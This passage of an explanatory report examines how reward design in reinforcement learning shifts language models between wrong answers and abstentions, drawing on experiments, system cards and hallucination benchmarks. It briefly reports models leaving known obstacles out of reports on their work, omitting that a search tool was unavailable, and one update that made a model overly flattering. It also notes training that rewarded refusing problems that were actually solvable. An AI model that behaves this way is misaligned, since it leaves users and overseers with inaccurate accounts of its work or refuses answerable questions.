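Faulty labels may have made this drawback worse. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and found that about 13% of o3-mini's edits had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem. If such a problem still had a solution, training rewarded the model for refusing to answer it. The two reviewers agreed only moderately, which suggests that even experts found some of these problems hard to judge.

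The formula also helps explain why the share of unanswerable problems in the mixture matters. A model that can't tell them from answerable ones can rely only on that share. At 1%, refusing raises the expected reward only on problems the model would solve less than about 1% of the time, and this mixture did little to increase refusals in the experiments. At 50%, such a model should refuse everything. Qwen2.5-7B instead refused about 95% of the unanswerable questions with that mixture and still got about 45% of the answerable ones right, down from 55% with no unanswerable problems. It must therefore have learned to tell the two kinds apart, at least in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a 30% mixture before it refused reliably, and it kept its accuracy at that level.

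It is less clear whether the habit carries over to factual questions. Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware results as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five accuracy tests were mathematical, so a model that refused every question outside mathematics would have scored 100% on SelfAware without losing accuracy on those tests. Testing the models on ordinary factual questions would have settled this. The scoring also counts a refusal only if the final answer is exactly "I don't know". A model that explained what was missing in other words would get no credit, so some of the improvement may come from learning the phrase.

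### OpenAI's models from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper includes an early comparison of SFT and RL. Human raters checked whether answers to tasks such as summarisation contained information missing from the supplied text. InstructGPT, trained with SFT and then RL, made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3, but the SFT model had a lower rate than InstructGPT. Because RL started from an SFT model, this is closer to a controlled comparison than most evidence about released models. The test measures faithfulness to a text rather than knowledge. InstructGPT's reward was based on human preferences, and the result fits the increase in false claims that Chen, Asai and colleagues found when a judge model rewarded overall quality.

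OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reports each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. If both figures are shares of all questions, the models must have abstained on the rest. The table also includes OpenAI's September 2025 comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini (listed there as GPT-5-thinking-mini) on SimpleQA.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong, share of attempts | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
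|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |

Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The same totals would result if o3 repeated o1's answers and then guessed at most of the questions o1 had declined, getting about two in five of those guesses right. OpenAI similarly noted that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and called for more research into the cause. The results for o4-mini need another explanation, because it also gave fewer right answers than o1. OpenAI pointed out that smaller models know less about the world. Since o1 was also a reasoning model trained with RL, none of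 these comparisons is between a model trained with RL and one trained without it.

The SimpleQA results illustrate Kalai and colleagues' argument about accuracy-only grading. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini gave 2 fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. Most of the drop in wrong answers came from abstaining more often, though GPT-5-mini was still wrong on just over half of the questions it attempted.

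### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about newer models

OpenAI now tests factual accuracy on conversations in which ChatGPT users flagged an error by an earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI checks whether the new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The difference was largest when the models reasoned little before answering. OpenAI shows the size of the improvement only in a chart and warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use.

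Choosing test conversations this way favours a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On the questions the old model got wrong, the new model will fail about 10% of the time, while the old one will probably repeat many of its mistakes. The size of this advantage depends on how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes them only to "prior models".

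Answer length can also affect the first measure, because it counts any answer with at least one error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, 33% of answers with 20 claims will contain an error, but only 20% of answers with 11 claims will. Length may therefore explain part of the improvement in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that also made fewer errors than their predecessors. Their answers on HealthBench, a set of health questions, were about 45% and 35% shorter, respectively. Astra's answers were about as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so length probably doesn't explain its improvement.

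On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version's answers to health questions were about 12% shorter, but that it made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna. Training for brevity and less flattery may have caused the increase, but so may other differences between the two versions.

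In another test, similar to the unanswerable mathematics problems, OpenAI gives a model a task that normally requires a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final message discloses this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the disclosure ten times as often as Astra. RL on difficult tasks therefore doesn't always make a model less likely to disclose that it lacks what it needs.

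The trend isn't uniform even within the GPT-6 family. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. In the models' card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A test that counts factual errors could miss these omissions because they aren't false statements.

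In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The third-party summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves 32.7% right. About 27% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. It rejected false premises in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

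### A benchmark that scores abstention

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and defines its hallucination rate as the share of those it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The last column of the table above uses the same measure. By that measure, o3 does worse than o4-mini on PersonQA, but it does better by the other two error measures. A model with a lower hallucination rate can also give more wrong answers. For example, a model with 20% right, 30% wrong and 50% abstentions has a rate of 37.5%, while one with 60% right, 20% wrong and 20% abstentions has a rate of 50%.

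*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post, lists hallucination rates for June 2026 of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a newsletter, Zieminski ranked Grok 4.20 first, at 17%, and attributed this to more frequent abstention. Zieminski considered an Opus model better overall because it combined a low hallucination rate with high accuracy.

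Artificial Analysis has since introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives the model's score as 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model's 4.2% hallucination rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

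Voss doesn't make clear which of three possible denominators the 4.2% uses, but the choice makes little difference. In the original benchmark, the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If version 1.1 keeps that rule, Carbon would have answered about 56% to 58% of the questions correctly and 2% to 4% wrongly, and abstained on roughly 40%. Those figures suggest both broad knowledge and a readiness to abstain. The results date from early November, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates those releases to 9 and 17 November.

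### Many differences and little disclosure

Two releases can differ in size, data, training, default instructions and tools, and a model that can search the web doesn't need to remember as many facts. With so many differences, almost any explanation will fit a handful of models. *Bigger models are not the way* attributes the high hallucination rates of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 to size and large amounts of factual training data. But it also describes Claude Fable 5 as one of the biggest models in the world, and Fable 5's rate was little more than half that of GPT-5.5.

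Outsiders could rule out some of these explanations if developers described their rewards. OpenAI describes model training in a few general paragraphs of the Astra card, stating that reinforcement learning teaches the models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It doesn't mention a reward for factual accuracy or for abstaining, and adds only that GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the same types of data and training. It discloses more about other behaviour, for example that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. OpenAI also specifies a ranking of right answers, abstentions and errors for its models, but the ranking doesn't reveal the reward or penalty for each.

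In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. According to Infobae, the company said it had given too much weight to immediate user ratings, such as a thumbs up. This is a rare case of a developer publicly tracing a change in a released model to a feedback signal. OpenAI has given no comparable explanation for the PersonQA results.

For a convincing test, a developer would need to train copies of the same large model with and without a reward for abstaining, then publish how often each answers correctly, answers incorrectly and abstains. Developers may well run such comparisons internally.

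### Agreement and conflict with the controlled experiments

The released models show the same tradeoff between errors and abstentions as the experiments. The change from o1 to o3 resembles the effect of the right-or-wrong reward in Wei and colleagues' tests without documents. The change from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini resembles the effect of their three-valued reward, which removed many wrong answers along with a few right ones. OpenAI may have used a similar reward for GPT-5-mini, but extra supervised examples of abstaining could produce the same pattern.

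The evidence conflicts on whether training a model to reason makes it less truthful. Li and Ng's comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones gave mixed results, and OpenAI's newer reasoning models make fewer errors than their predecessors. These results are compatible if the choice of reward matters more than the use of RL itself, which is also the simplest interpretation of the experiments by Wei and Shi and their colleagues.

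Even the largest models seem to need training in when to abstain from questions that test recall. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the 94% rate on AA-Omniscience, has 1.6 trillion parameters. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the three-valued reward helped larger models less, which might suggest that very large models have little left to gain. The apparent conflict may come from the tests, since Wei and colleagues compared sizes on questions that came with documents, whereas AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall.
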